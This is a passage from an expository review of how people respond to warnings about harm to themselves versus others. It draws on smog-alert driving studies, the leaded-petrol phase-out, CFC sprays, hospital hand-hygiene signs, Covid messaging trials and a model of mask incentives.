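A researcher still has to decide how far from the line to look, which is called the bandwidth. Days within a narrow bandwidth are more alike, but there are fewer of them, so chance has more influence. A result that holds at many bandwidths is therefore more believable. The method also measures only what an alert adds on the day, so it would not detect the effect of a summer-long campaign that persuaded somebody to take the bus every day.

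### Joggers and drivers in Atlanta

Noonan used this method to study both exercise and driving in Atlanta, where the alerts came with both kinds of advice but no special incentives such as free buses. On 35 days in the summer of 2005, seven of which had alerts, two students sat on benches in Piedmont Park, a large central park, and recorded who went past. They counted 4,047 groups, many of them just one person.

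At 85 ppb, an alert did not detectably change the total number of people going past, but it reduced the share of groups that were exercising. That share was about 43% around the threshold and fell by 16 to 33 percentage points, depending on the bandwidth. The elderly share of each group fell by about five points at narrow bandwidths, though this faded at wider ones. The results for children and women were too unstable to mean much. Groups were also larger by about one person on alert days, perhaps because some joggers slowed to a walk, or because people who exercise alone can change their plans more easily than people meeting friends.

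The fall in exercise is large, but it was measured on only seven alert days. Counting thousands of passersby doesn't make up for having so few days, because anything unusual about one of them would have affected everyone the students saw that day. The students also had to guess people's ages, and they could not tell whether the missing joggers had stayed at home or gone out early, before the ozone built up.

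To study driving, Noonan used travel diaries that households had kept for the regional planning agency. Each household recorded its trips on two randomly chosen days, and 991 did so during the 2001 ozone season. None of the estimates showed a clear change in mileage at the threshold. They ranged from 17% fewer miles to 18% more, depending on the bandwidth and on how the analysis weighted the households.

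One version of Noonan's analysis did suggest that people drove less. He mostly used the logarithm of mileage, which limits the influence of very long journeys. When he instead used plain miles and left out two households that had driven more than 500 miles in a day, he found a fall in driving that was statistically significant only by a weaker standard than researchers usually require. The fall disappeared when he looked only at daytime driving, the driving that can affect that day's ozone peak.

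Noonan thinks it unlikely that some households drove less for other people's sake while others drove more to stay out of the smog, and that the two effects cancelled out. Mileage would then have varied more between households on alert days, but it varied slightly less. The survey left out households that made no trips. If alerts had persuaded many people to stay at home, fewer households should have appeared in the data just above the threshold, but slightly more appeared.

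Joggers thus seem to have responded to the alerts much more than drivers did, as the model of self-interest predicts. But the two sets of data are four years apart, and the driving estimates are so imprecise that a 10% fall, which would have been a great success for the programme, remains possible. Skipping a run is also easy, whereas getting to work without a car is difficult in much of Atlanta. The gap between joggers and drivers is therefore not all due to who benefits, even though an alert warns both groups of the same hazard and comes from the same source.

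People kept driving even though most knew that cars contributed to the problem. Henry, Steeh and Rivera (1998), in *Ozone Reduction Survey Results*, report on telephone interviews with 1,275 Atlanta residents in autumn 1997. Of these residents, 82% knew that car emissions were a major cause of ground-level ozone, and 80% agreed that their own behaviour could make a difference. On average, they said ozone affected them more through damage to the environment than through their own health. Yet 66% could not think of anything they would change in response to an ozone warning. Of the practical obstacles the interviewers listed, people agreed most strongly that driving was their only way of getting to work.

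When the interviewers offered specific options, 76% said they intended to drive fewer miles. As with the interactive radon maps in Ireland, stated intentions may not be a good guide to what people do.

### Where people did drive less

An earlier study of Atlanta, Henry and Gordon's *Driving less for better air* (2003), was more encouraging. It analysed surveys of drivers in 1998, early in the programme. According to Noonan, it found that commuters drove 5.5 fewer miles on alert days, and that government employees cut back even more. The alerts may have worked better while they were new. But traffic counts from the same summer, which Noonan also cites, were only slightly lower than expected on alert days, and the difference may have been due to chance.

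Employers seem to have mattered a great deal. Henry and Gordon found a significant fall in driving when they took account of employers' participation in programmes to improve air quality, and concluded that changing a habit like driving probably requires "institutional mediation". An employer can make it much easier not to drive by organising car pools or letting people work from home. The result is partly evidence for institutional change, since the information worked better once companies had changed their arrangements. Those companies' employees might also have cared more about clean air to begin with.

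Cutter and Neidell provide the best evidence that an appeal can reduce driving. They compared data from traffic monitors on Bay Area freeways from 2001 to 2004, a period with 23 alerts, with data from monitors in Los Angeles, which had no similar appeals to drivers. Alerts reduced daily traffic by 2.5% to 3.5%, or about 2,000 of the 66,000 vehicles that passed an average monitor each day. Total daily use of BART, the regional rail system, did not change detectably.

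The timing suggests that most of the trips people gave up were optional. Traffic fell during and after the morning rush but not in the evening rush, although commuters have to travel both ways. It also fell after 8 p.m., when driving less has almost no effect on that day's ozone. Perhaps people gave up the trips that were easiest to give up, whether or not this reduced ozone. Cutter and Neidell found no statistically significant effect on ozone, although their estimates are too uncertain to rule out a useful one. In their working paper, they doubt that such programmes can do much in places with worse public transport and less environmentally minded residents. In the abstract of the published version, they are more favourable and see a potential role for such programmes.

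If the missing drivers stayed off the road for the public's sake, about one in thirty gave up something for strangers without any law requiring it. That would be evidence that warnings about collective harm can change what individuals do. But some of these people may have been protecting themselves. Noonan describes research by Neidell, who found that attendance at the zoo and the Griffith Park Observatory in Los Angeles fell on smog alert days, mainly among young and elderly visitors. Neidell also found fewer hospital visits for breathing problems on alert days, especially among children, which suggests that families were keeping them out of the smog. A family that cancels a trip to the zoo for its children's sake also leaves the car at home, and traffic counts can't distinguish that family from people who stayed off the road for the public's sake.

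Free public transport does not seem to be an easy way to get more people to respond. From 2004 the Bay Area offered free rides on some alert days, which let Sexton (2010), in *Rationing Public Goods by Cooperation or Pecuniary Incentives*, separate the effect of the appeal from that of the fare. The appeal alone reduced car trips and increased carpooling, but adding free fares increased car trips. More people rode public transport when it was free, but apparently most were regular riders or people making extra trips, not drivers who had left their cars at home. Sexton suggests that the free fare may have made people feel less of a duty to cooperate. This result is not very secure, since a later review lists the 2012 published version among the studies that found appeals ineffective.

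### When self-protection adds to the smog

Shutting the windows didn't affect the smog in the hypothetical city of drivers, but real people can make smog worse when they protect themselves. A cyclist who hears that the air is dangerous may drive instead, which reduces the cyclist's exposure but adds exhaust to the air everyone else breathes. Someone who usually waits outside for a bus has a similar reason to drive.

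In Cutter and Neidell's simple model, giving up an optional trip lets a person feel virtuous and avoid the smog. Taking the train feels just as virtuous but means more time outdoors, so it is less attractive for optional trips. This may be why they found signs of lower BART use around 3 p.m., when ozone peaks. When some drivers stay off the road, traffic also moves faster, which tempts other people to drive. A small telephone survey that Cutter and Neidell cite found that people who had not heard about an alert, or had ignored it, made more trips than usual on alert days.

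In Salt Lake City, people may have put protecting themselves ahead of driving less. In *Do air quality alerts reduce traffic?*, Tribby, Miller and colleagues (2013) examined ten years of traffic in two Utah counties, where ozone builds up in summer and fine particles in winter. On alert days, traffic fell a little in the city centre but rose by more at the edge of the metropolitan area, particularly in winter. In an earlier summary of their work, which used 28 traffic counters, Tribby and colleagues report that the increases were especially clear on the canyon roads to the east. They suggest that people were driving to the mountains to escape the bad air.

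A newer study from northern Utah measured walking as well as driving. In *How does Regional Air Pollution affect Pedestrian, Car, and Transit Use?*, Tiwari, Singleton and Park (2026) compared days in Cache County in 2018 and 2019 by air-quality category, adjusting for weather, season and day of the week. On "orange" days, when the air was clearly poor, walking was 12.7% lower and car traffic 5.1% higher than on "green" days. Bus use did not change significantly. On moderately polluted days, walking fell most in neighbourhoods where more people owned cars, perhaps because some car owners drove instead.

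Neither Utah study compares days just above and below an alert threshold, so people may have been responding to visible haze rather than to the alerts. Heavier traffic also makes the air worse, so cause and effect could be reversed. But Caplan, in *Air quality advisories may not have the desired impact*, similarly concludes that official advisories during winter smog failed to reduce the number of car trips in northern Utah in an earlier period.

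For somebody with asthma, driving to the mountains may be a sensible response to the health warning, but officials want people to drive less. A more frightening alert could increase both the benefit to the person who heeds it and the harm to everyone else.

### Leaving health out of the message

Officials could try to avoid this conflict by talking about pollution without mentioning health. Claise, Etner and colleagues (2022), in *Air pollution and hazard mitigation*, tested a version of this idea in a Paris laboratory with 168 adults in fixed groups of four. In each of ten rounds, players received 20 units of money and faced a 25% chance of falling ill from air pollution and losing 10 units. They divided their money between self-protection, a shared fund for cleaner air, and savings.

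Each unit a player spent on self-protection lowered that player's own risk by 0.4 percentage points, which was worth 0.04 units on average. Each unit put into the shared fund lowered the risk of everyone in the group by 0.25 percentage points and also paid each of them 0.4 units, to represent a better environment.

| Use of one unit | Average return to the player | Average return to the group of four |
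|---|---|---|
| Savings | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Self-protection | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Shared fund | 0.425 | 1.70 |

A player who cared only about their own average payout would therefore save everything, but the group would do best if everyone put all their money in the shared fund. In practice, players saved 9.8 units on average, gave 7.1 to the fund and spent 3.1 on self-protection. Contributions to the fund fell over the ten rounds.

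Before playing, some groups read that air pollution causes heart disease, strokes and lung cancer, with pictures of the damage. Others read that it spreads ticks and tiger mosquitoes, blackens buildings and harms plants. The rest read neither message. The detailed results show no significant increase in self-protection from the health message, although the paper's abstract reports one. The health message did raise contributions to the shared fund. The environmental message raised them more, from about 6 units without a message to about 8, and reduced spending on self-protection. Both messages led people to save less.

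These results suggest that a frightening message about health need not make people selfish. But self-protection in this game returned only 4% of what it cost, so the players had little reason to choose it however worried they were. Wearing a mask or spending a day indoors is much more worthwhile in real smog. The analysis also seems to treat each player's ten decisions as separate evidence, even though the players in a group could respond to one another, so the differences are probably less certain than they look.

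From 2016 to 2020, officials in the German city of Stuttgart announced days of high particle pollution on road signs, radio and television, and urged people to leave their cars at home. They also lowered public transport fares on those days. The announcements stressed the benefits to the whole city and did not explicitly warn about health, so they were close to a pure warning about collective harm. Stuttgart had good public transport and a Green mayor.

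Dangel and Goeschl (2025), in *Air Quality Alerts and Don't Drive Appeals*, measured the response to these appeals with 56 traffic counters in and around Stuttgart, using Munich as a comparison. At best, the appeals reduced traffic in the city by about 0.6% on average. Traffic fell by about 3% on the first three days of an appeal, but the effect faded if the appeal went on. When at least nine days had passed since the previous appeal, traffic in the city centre fell by nearly 5%. Traffic also appeared to rebound on the second day after an appeal ended, which suggests that some drivers had only postponed their trips.

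In two telephone surveys in early 2016, at least 90% of respondents had heard of the programme, so low awareness does not explain the weak response. Between 15% and 25% said they drove less during appeals, but the traffic counts suggest that far fewer did so, or that they cut back very little.

Warnings about personal harm also lose their effect over time. In Los Angeles, according to Noonan, people who avoided the smog on the first day of an episode had largely resumed their normal habits by the second. People tire of protecting even themselves when smog lasts, and those asked to drive less for others' sake have less reason to keep going.

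Stuttgart dropped the alerts in 2020 because, officials said, the air had become cleaner. The appeals can hardly have contributed much to that improvement. They were part of a larger plan to meet European air-quality limits. Under that plan, the city also banned highly polluting vehicles from a low-emission zone, lowered speed limits on busy streets and bought cleaner buses and trains, and these measures worked on days without alerts too.

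## Leaded petrol

Drivers gave up less by switching to unleaded petrol than by staying off the road on a smoggy day, because they could still make the same journeys. Oil companies had added lead to petrol since the 1920s as a cheap way to stop knocking, in which fuel ignites too early and can ruin the engine. The lead came out of the exhaust as fine particles, which people breathed in or swallowed with dust and food. Lead is most dangerous to young children, because it can damage a growing brain.

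In *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985) estimated for the EPA that petrol supplied about half the lead in Americans' blood during the 1970s. They wrote that each driver who used leaded petrol bore only an "infinitesimal fraction" of the harm it did. A warning about leaded petrol was therefore a warning about collective harm, even for parents, because switching to unleaded would not stop their children from breathing other drivers' exhaust.

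### A popular cause in Britain

Britain's best-known campaign against leaded petrol was CLEAR, the Campaign for Lead-free Air. According to Wilson (1989), who ran it, CLEAR began in January 1982 with £250,000 from a single backer, Godfrey Bradman. In polls, about 90% of people supported removing lead from petrol.

Very few of these supporters wrote to the government unprompted. Hansard (1982), the official record of Parliament, shows that the Department of Transport received 82 letters about lead in petrol in the first four months of that year. The Department of the Environment had received 75 by 24 May, three-quarters of them from members of Parliament. CLEAR then asked its supporters to write, and another 130 letters soon arrived, mostly from the public. Supporters seem to have needed an organiser to prompt them, and that organiser relied on a rich man who was willing to pay for everybody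 else's benefit.

Ministers resisted the campaign for 15 months. Wilson recalls one of them telling Parliament that probably no more than 10% of cars could run on unleaded petrol. In April 1983, the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an independent body that advised the government, reviewed the evidence and recommended removing lead from petrol. The government accepted its advice within 30 minutes. Wilson is not a neutral witness, but the speed of the reversal suggests that the report mattered a great deal. Britain then helped persuade the European Community to require every member state to make unleaded petrol available by October 1989.

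An older policy had already started to reduce lead in the air without drivers having to choose anything. The government decided in 1981 to lower the legal limit on lead in petrol, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Britain's campaign to banish toxic lead from gasoline revs up* reports. At the end of 1985 the limit fell from 0.40 to 0.15 grams per litre. According to Hansard (1990), lead in the air fell by about half between 1985 and 1988. Unleaded petrol still had only about 3% of the market at the end of that period, so nearly all the improvement must have come from the lower limit on refiners.

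### What changed at the pump

Unleaded petrol went on sale in Britain in June 1986, according to Autocar's *Throwback Thursday 1989*, and hardly anybody bought it at first. The market shares below come from ministers' answers to Parliament, including those in Hansard (1990) and Hansard (1991).

| Date | Unleaded share of petrol sold | How much cheaper per gallon | Stations selling it |
|---|---|---|---|
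| April 1987 | Under 0.1% | – | – |
| December 1987 | 0.13% | – | – |
| December 1988 | 3.14% | About 6p | 11% during 1988 |
| Mid-February 1989 | 5.5% | About 6p | – |
| June 1989 | Over 19% | About 10p | At least 50% |
| December 1989 | 28.34% | About 12p | – |
| December 1990 | About 38% | – | – |

The share rose fastest after the 1989 Budget, when the chancellor increased the tax advantage of unleaded petrol by 4p a gallon. Hansard gives an official estimate that the resulting 10p gap would save a driver covering 10,000 miles a year about £35. Many engines needed a small adjustment first, for which most dealers charged £10 to £20. On these figures, the adjustment would pay for itself within seven months. At the earlier gap of 6p, it could have taken almost a year.

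Several other things changed at about the same time. The *Daily Mail* took up the cause of unleaded petrol in November 1988, and the Queen had her cars converted in front of television cameras in February 1989. That April, the government paid for a television campaign urging drivers to have their cars adjusted and use unleaded. Ministers later called the campaign a success (Hansard, 1989). Unleaded petrol also became much easier to find. The sales figures can't show how much each of these changes contributed.

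The earliest figures are a poor test of how much drivers cared, because pumps were scarce and somebody who wanted unleaded petrol in 1987 might have had to go a long way to get it. But availability probably doesn't fully explain the low sales. In 1988 as a whole, unleaded made up 0.4% of petrol sales, while 11% of stations stocked it. If those stations were of average size, unleaded was about 4% of the petrol they sold. The same calculation for June 1989 gives as much as 38%. The 1988 estimate is rough, because stations were adding unleaded pumps during the year, but it suggests that many drivers who could have bought unleaded did not.

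Sales had started to rise before the Budget and the television campaign, so the newspaper publicity may have helped. But the share rose by only about two percentage points between December and mid-February, compared with more than 13 points over the next four months or so.

Concern for children doesn't explain this timing very well, because most people had wanted the lead removed for years. In the early 1990s a CLEAR survey found that 90% of people would pay more for lead-free fuel. British governments kept it cheaper than leaded, but leaded petrol still made up about 62% of sales in December 1990. Some of those buyers had little choice, since by the motor industry's estimate only about two-thirds of cars could use unleaded, some of them only after an adjustment. By then, more than half of the drivers who could easily use unleaded were probably buying it.

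### The fear of a broken engine

Lead also lubricates an engine's valves, and many drivers worried that their engines would wear out without it. Löfgren and Hammar (1999), in *The Phase-Out of Leaded Gasoline in the EU*, argue that this fear slowed the change across Europe. Millions of people went on paying extra for leaded petrol, although Löfgren and Hammar conclude that maintenance costs in normal use were about the same with either fuel. Tests had found that unleaded petrol could damage older engines under extreme conditions, such as long periods at high speed.

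The two economists, from Gothenburg, compared nine European countries between 1985 and 1997. They related leaded petrol's share to the price gap between leaded and unleaded, income per person and the proportion of cars with catalytic converters, since those cars have to use unleaded. The price gap had a surprisingly small effect. At the average gap, a 1% increase in the gap was associated with a fall of only 0.09 percentage points in leaded petrol's share. If this relationship holds for larger changes, doubling the gap would reduce the share by about nine percentage points.

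Löfgren and Hammar take this as a sign that drivers lacked reliable information. They suggest that mechanics and car dealers had a reason to recommend leaded petrol, because customers could easily blame them if a valve failed on unleaded but were less likely to connect a corroded exhaust with leaded fuel. This is plausible, but they did not measure what drivers believed, and habit or the bother of having an engine adjusted could produce the same result. British drivers had heard conflicting advice, since ministers once said that 10% of cars were suitable for unleaded but by 1989 were saying that 60% could easily be adapted.

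People already believed that lead harmed children. If Löfgren and Hammar are right, it would have helped to tell drivers that switching to unleaded petrol would not damage their own engines and cost them a new cylinder head.

Their data also raise doubts about the British figures. After adjusting for differences in living costs, they put the British price gap at about five US cents a litre in each year from 1988 to 1990, whereas ministers said it was growing. If the gap hardly grew, the publicity and the new pumps must have accounted for more of the jump. Catalytic converters can't explain it, because almost no British cars had them until after 1990.

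Sales in Denmark and France fit the price explanation better than the idea that drivers switched out of concern about lead. In 1989 unleaded had 57% of the market in Denmark and 2% in France. Few cars in either country had catalytic converters, but the price gap between leaded and unleaded was nearly three times as large in Denmark. Danish drivers may also have had more places to buy unleaded. Greater concern about lead is unlikely to explain such a large difference on its own.

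In Britain, leaded petrol still had 28% of the market in 1997, despite concern about lead and a discount on unleaded. Ordinary filling stations stopped selling it only when a European ban took effect in 2000.

### The wrong fuel in American cars

In the United States, leaded petrol was cheaper than unleaded, and some drivers went to considerable trouble to keep using it. Most new American cars from 1975 onwards had catalytic converters, in which exhaust gases pass over a large surface coated with metals such as platinum. These metals help turn carbon monoxide and unburned fuel into carbon dioxide and water. Lead sticks to the metal and stops the gases from reaching it. Schwartz and colleagues report that newer cars with converters ruined by lead emitted six times as much unburned fuel and four times as much carbon monoxide as those with working converters.

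Cars with converters had a warning near the fuel cap to use only unleaded petrol, and a narrow filler neck meant to keep out the wider nozzles on leaded pumps. The Los Angeles Times article *Smog Control Abuse Cited* describes an EPA survey of 4,426 vehicles in 14 cities, which found that 14% of them had run on leaded petrol when they should have used unleaded. Earlier EPA surveys found 13.5% in 1982 and 15.5% in 1983. Schwartz and colleagues thought the true rates were probably higher, because owners could refuse an inspection.

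Surveys in California found much less of this "misfuelling". Observers at service stations saw it in about 2% of cases between 1977 and 1982, according to *Vehicle misfueling in California*. Drivers gave price, engine performance and difficulty finding unleaded among their main reasons. Most had altered the narrow filler neck, so they can hardly have picked up the wrong nozzle by mistake.

The surveys may differ partly because of their methods. An inspector can find signs that a car has used leaded petrol, but an observer at a pump sees only one visit. Drivers may also be less likely to misfuel when somebody is watching. Misfuelling was more than twice as common at self-service pumps as at those with an attendant. Federal law prohibited attendants from putting leaded petrol in cars that required unleaded, but it did not apply to drivers who did it themselves, although many states had laws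 that did.

EPA Journal's *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985) reports that leaded petrol was typically seven cents a gallon cheaper than regular unleaded. Someone who drove 10,000 miles a year at 20 miles per gallon would therefore save $35 a year by buying leaded. But lead corrodes exhausts and fouls spark plugs. Schwartz and colleagues estimated that cutting the lead in petrol by about 90% would reduce maintenance costs by about $17 a year for a car driven that far. On these figures, a driver who considered only their own costs would choose leaded.

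EPA Journal gives a very different figure for cars with converters, whose owners supposedly lost about 19 cents a gallon by using leaded petrol, through extra repairs and poorer performance. If that was correct, misfuelling lost money even for drivers who didn't care about harming strangers, and a warning about the owner's own costs was failing too. Drivers could see the pump price at every visit, but the repair bill came much later and might have had another cause.

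The EPA considered a public education campaign but did not expect it to achieve much. Schwartz and colleagues explained that many drivers might lose money by switching, even if society gained a great deal, because the price gap was large and most of the harm fell on other people. The agency also considered stricter enforcement. In 1982 misfuelling was less than half as common in areas that regularly inspected cars' emissions as elsewhere, although the difference shrank the following year.

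Annual inspections for the rest of the country would have cost about $650 million a year, slightly more than having refiners remove most of the lead from all leaded petrol. Inspections also would not have affected about 85% of leaded petrol, which went to older vehicles that were allowed to use it.

### From blood tests to a new limit

The EPA first limited lead in petrol in 1973, to protect both public health and catalytic converters. A national health survey measured lead in the blood of about 10,000 Americans between 1976 and 1980. Average levels rose each summer, when people drove more, and fell over the whole period as refiners used less lead. Schwartz adjusted for age, income and other influences, and estimated in EPA Journal that the reduction in petrol lead had lowered blood lead by 40%.

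An experiment in Turin made it much less likely that the link between lead in petrol and lead in blood was a coincidence. Researchers changed the mix of lead isotopes (slightly different forms of the element) in local petrol, and the mix in residents' blood then changed as well.

The evidence arrived around the time the Reagan White House announced a review of the lead limits, in August 1981. Almost everyone expected the review to weaken them. Loeb's *Leading the Charge* recounts that the EPA instead tightened the limits in October 1982, and that many refiners that had fought regulation for decades opposed loosening it. The new limit was 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol. The agency expected lead to disappear gradually as old cars were scrapped, but misfuelling (putting leaded petrol in cars that required unleaded) kept demand higher than it had predicted.

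In March 1984 EPA economists published an analysis showing that the benefits of a much tighter limit on lead in petrol would far exceed its cost. The agency proposed such a limit that August and finalized it in March 1985. Refiners had to reduce lead to 0.5 grams per gallon by July 1985 and to 0.1 grams by January 1986. Refiners that cut lead early could save the extra reductions for later or sell them to competitors, which the EPA expected to lower the total cost by about $200 million.

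| Estimated effect of the new limit in 1986 | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Children's medical care and special education | 600 |
| Less pollution from misfuelled cars | 222 |
| Lower maintenance costs | 914 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| Extra cost of refining | −608 |

The economists estimated that the limit would keep 172,000 children below the blood-lead level at which doctors recommended further tests. They counted savings on treatment and schooling for these children, but put no value on any loss of intelligence at lower levels of lead, because the evidence was still disputed. New research also linked lead to high blood pressure in men. Including this effect would have raised the benefits from three times the cost to more than ten times, but the agency did not rely on the research because other scientists had not had time to examine it.

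More than half of the benefits in the table are savings for vehicle owners, so the rule looks less like a sacrifice for strangers. But the health and pollution benefits alone, at $822 million, still exceeded the cost. With so little lead allowed, leaded petrol would also become more expensive to make than regular unleaded, so drivers would have much less reason to misfuel.

Albert Nichols, who directed the EPA's economic analysis, wrote in EPA Journal that the large health gains had helped to speed up the decision and tighten the timetable. He was describing his own office's work, but the order of events supports his account. The same evidence probably did much less to change what drivers bought, because a regulator could count the benefit to every child in the country, while a driver at the pump saw mainly a seven-cent saving on leaded petrol.

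The switch to unleaded petrol was due partly to science and partly to catalytic converters, which would have required it even if lead had been harmless. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from the start of 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021.

### The sprays people gave up

Americans gave up many aerosol sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) before the federal government banned them, which is the main counterexample to the story of leaded petrol. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. One person's hairspray made no noticeable difference to that risk. Yet EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products* (1978) reports that CFC releases from aerosols fell from 511 million pounds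 in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, the year before the ban. The main difference from petrol was probably that switching required almost no sacrifice. Pumps and sprays with other propellants worked as well, and the federal product safety agency, CPSC, found that CFC-free products typically cost 8 to 19 cents less. In the decision model, a little concern for strangers is enough to make people switch when they give up almost nothing, and people who save money by switching need none. Companies also made the choice for many of their customers. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) recounts how SC Johnson and a few other firms dropped CFCs and advertised against them so successfully that almost every American company followed before the ban. Some companies may have switched because they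 expected the ban, which the agencies had announced well in advance. But most of Europe kept using CFC sprays after the same warning, so even a cheap and equally good substitute did not guarantee that people would switch.

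## Experiments with messages about harm to oneself and to others

Experiments can get closer to people's motives than sales figures, which can't show how many Americans gave up CFC sprays to protect strangers and how many just wanted a cheaper deodorant. Experimenters can give similar people different reasons to take the same precaution. If people heed warnings only for their own sake, only a message about danger to themselves should work.

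### Soap in hospitals

When hospital staff clean their hands, they protect their patients and, to some extent, themselves. Grant and Hofmann (2011), in *It's Not All About Me*, tested which is the better reason to give them. In an American hospital, a safety officer put one of three signs, chosen at random, above each of 66 soap and gel dispensers. One read "Hand hygiene prevents you from catching diseases." Another read "Hand hygiene prevents patients from catching diseases." The third, which the hospital's managers had written, read "Gel in, wash out."

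A support team measured soap and gel use by filling each dispenser and weighing what was left two weeks later, once before the signs went up and once afterwards. The team did not know what the researchers expected to find, and the hospital's employees did not know about the study.

This method could not show who had used the soap, and somebody might have read a sign at one dispenser and used another. Grant and Hofmann therefore ran a second experiment nine months later in eight of the hospital's other units, which experts had paired by type of patient. One unit in each pair got the sign about "you" and the other the sign about "patients". Observers with nursing qualifications secretly recorded whether staff cleaned their hands before and after touching a patient.

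| Sign | Soap and gel used, before | Soap and gel used, after | Hands cleaned, before | Hands cleaned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You" | 35% | 34% | 80% | 80% |
| "Patients" | 37% | 54% | 81% | 89% |
| "Gel in, wash out" | 38% | 40% | – | – |

Staff responded to the sign about patients but not to the one about themselves. Grant and Hofmann suggest that health workers feel invulnerable because they remember many times when they didn't wash their hands and didn't get sick. In terms of the decision model, nurses may be sure that dirty hands spread disease but have a low credence that they will catch it themselves. So staff may have responded to the warning about patients because they found it easier to believe, rather than because they care more about patients than about themselves.

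The second experiment is weaker evidence than it appears in the table. It covered only 567 occasions when staff should have cleaned their hands, and only four units had each sign. Hand cleaning improved by about nine percentage points more with the "patients" sign than with the "you" sign, but a rough calculation from the published counts suggests that chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Doctors improved under both signs, although the observers saw few of them. Both experiments ended after two weeks, before staff had much time to get used to the signs.

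A much larger trial found no overall benefit from signs about patients. *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs* (Vander Weg, Perencevich and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of putting up signs that stressed how hand cleaning benefits patients in 58 units of nine American veterans' hospitals. Staff cleaned their hands 48.9% of the time when entering a patient's room before the signs went up, and 50.1% of the time over roughly the next six months. The rate on leaving a room rose from 63.8% to 65.2%. Neither change was statistically significant. Hand cleaning got worse in units that changed their signs every week, though this may have been chance.

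Vander Weg and colleagues did not test signs about protecting staff, so their trial can't show which reason works better. Some units may also have had similar signs already. But the trial measured what people did on more than 30,000 occasions, and it makes the large effect in Grant and Hofmann's hospital look less typical.

### "Don't get it" and "don't spread it"

Covid-19 let researchers compare the two kinds of message on a disease that threatened nearly everybody. Jordan, Yoeli and Rand ran the first two studies in *Don't get it or don't spread it* (2021) between 14 and 16 March 2020, when the United States had fewer than 2,000 confirmed cases. They recruited 2,176 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Participants read a text and a flyer that described the virus as a serious threat to "you", to "your community", or to both. In the first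 study, a comparison group read nothing.

Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how firmly they intended to take precautions such as washing their hands more often and staying at home. In the first study, the average was 76.4 without a message, 79.2 with the personal message and 81.9 with the public one. Across both studies, the average was about 2.5 points higher with the public message than with the personal one. Combining the two messages worked no better than the public message alone.

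This advantage had disappeared by late April, when the country had between 500,000 and a million confirmed cases. Jordan and colleagues tested updated messages on 3,985 people and asked about their intentions before and after reading. All three messages raised intentions by three to four points, with no meaningful difference between them. Perhaps people had by then heard both reasons so often that it no longer mattered which one a flyer used. The later studies also asked about different precautions, and about what people would do after stay-at-home orders ended, so the two rounds are not strictly comparable.

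None of the messages detectably changed how threatening people thought the virus was, to themselves or to the public. This is a problem for the decision model, in which information changes behaviour only by raising credence. The messages may instead have reminded people of a reason to act on what they already believed. As in the survey by Globig and colleagues, people who saw a serious danger to the public tended to report stronger intentions, and this link was stronger than the link between perceived personal danger and intentions.

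People may say they intend to do something just to sound considerate, though. In December 2020, Jordan and colleagues tried to measure something closer to behavior, using a newsletter with 152,556 subscribers. It included a link to apps that tell people when they have been near someone infected. Of those who opened the email, 6.3% clicked the link when the message was about getting treatment sooner, 6.6% when it was about not infecting others, and 7.3% when it gave both reasons. But the newsletter's publisher divided subscribers by surname instead of at random, and sent each message on a different day with different news. Any of this could explain such small differences, and people who clicked the link may not have installed an app.

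Other tests have had mixed results. Jordan and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment by Banker and Park, in which advertisements linked to official health advice. Fewer people clicked on "protect your community" than on "protect yourself", while "protect your loved ones" did as well as "protect yourself". In Denmark, Falco and Zaccagni sent people text messages about staying at home. Messages that mentioned the reader or the reader's family raised intentions to stay in, but no message clearly increased the number who later reported doing so. In a Japanese replication, *Self-Interested Framed and Prosocially Framed Messaging Can Equally Promote COVID-19 Prevention Intention* (2021), Miyajima and Murakami measured only intentions and found that self-interested and prosocial messages raised them about equally.

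Grimani, Antonopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Motivational effectiveness of prosocial public health messaging to reduce respiratory infection risk*, reviewed 36 randomised trials and combined the results of those that had suitable data. Compared with control groups, messages about protecting the public and messages about oneself each raised intentions by 0.08 standard deviations, and messages about loved ones raised them by 0.09. On Jordan and colleagues' 100-point scale, 0.08 standard deviations is a little over one point. These averages provide little reason to prefer messages about other people, although the review recommends giving them priority. No trial that measured behaviour met the conditions for the combined analysis.

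*Can a Trusted Messenger Change Behavior when Information is Plentiful?*, by Banerjee, Alsan and colleagues, reports on a trial covering 28 million people in West Bengal during a pandemic. Video messages from a trusted figure led people to take more precautions. Who sends a message may matter at least as much as whether it asks people to protect themselves or others.

### Masks as self-protection and as a gift

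A mask makes the wearer less likely to catch a disease and less likely to pass it on. Suppose wearing one is worth $1 to the wearer and $3 to the people nearby, while the discomfort costs the wearer $2. Together they gain $4 at a cost of $2, but a selfish person wouldn't wear the mask. In the decision model, a person would wear it only if they valued a stranger's gain more than a third as much as their own.

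Salanié and Treich (2020) add in *Public and private incentives for self-protection* that people who feel protected may take more risks. The economist Sam Peltzman made this argument in 1975, claiming that drivers who had to wear seatbelts had more accidents. In an epidemic, the extra risk also falls on others, because a person's chance of infection depends on how many other people are out. So if everybody wears a mask and goes out more, some of the masks' benefit disappears.

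In their model, compulsory masks reduce infections if people increase their time outside by less than 1% when an extra hour there becomes 1% less risky. If people increase it by more than 1%, infections rise, however good the masks are.

Suppose the number is 0.5 and masks make each encounter 10% less risky. Suppose also that a person's risk is proportional both to their own time outside and to everyone else's. People then spend nearly 4% more time outside. Because everyone does this, encounters rise by about 7%, and the risk of infection falls by 3% or 4% instead of 10%.

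In this simple version of the model, society gains more from extra mask-wearing than the wearer does if the same number is smaller than the ratio of the protection a mask gives others to the protection it gives the wearer. If a mask protects others twice as well as the wearer, for example, the number has to be below two. When the number is below the ratio, private incentives fall short of what is best for society, so a government has a reason to encourage masks even if everyone already wears one as often as is best for themselves.

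The ratio is zero for seatbelts, because a belt doesn't protect people in other cars. The model therefore implies that governments should not encourage seatbelts, and should even discourage them if belted drivers endanger others by driving faster. But it assumes that people judge their own risks correctly. Many drivers didn't wear seatbelts until the law required them, which is a good reason to doubt that assumption.

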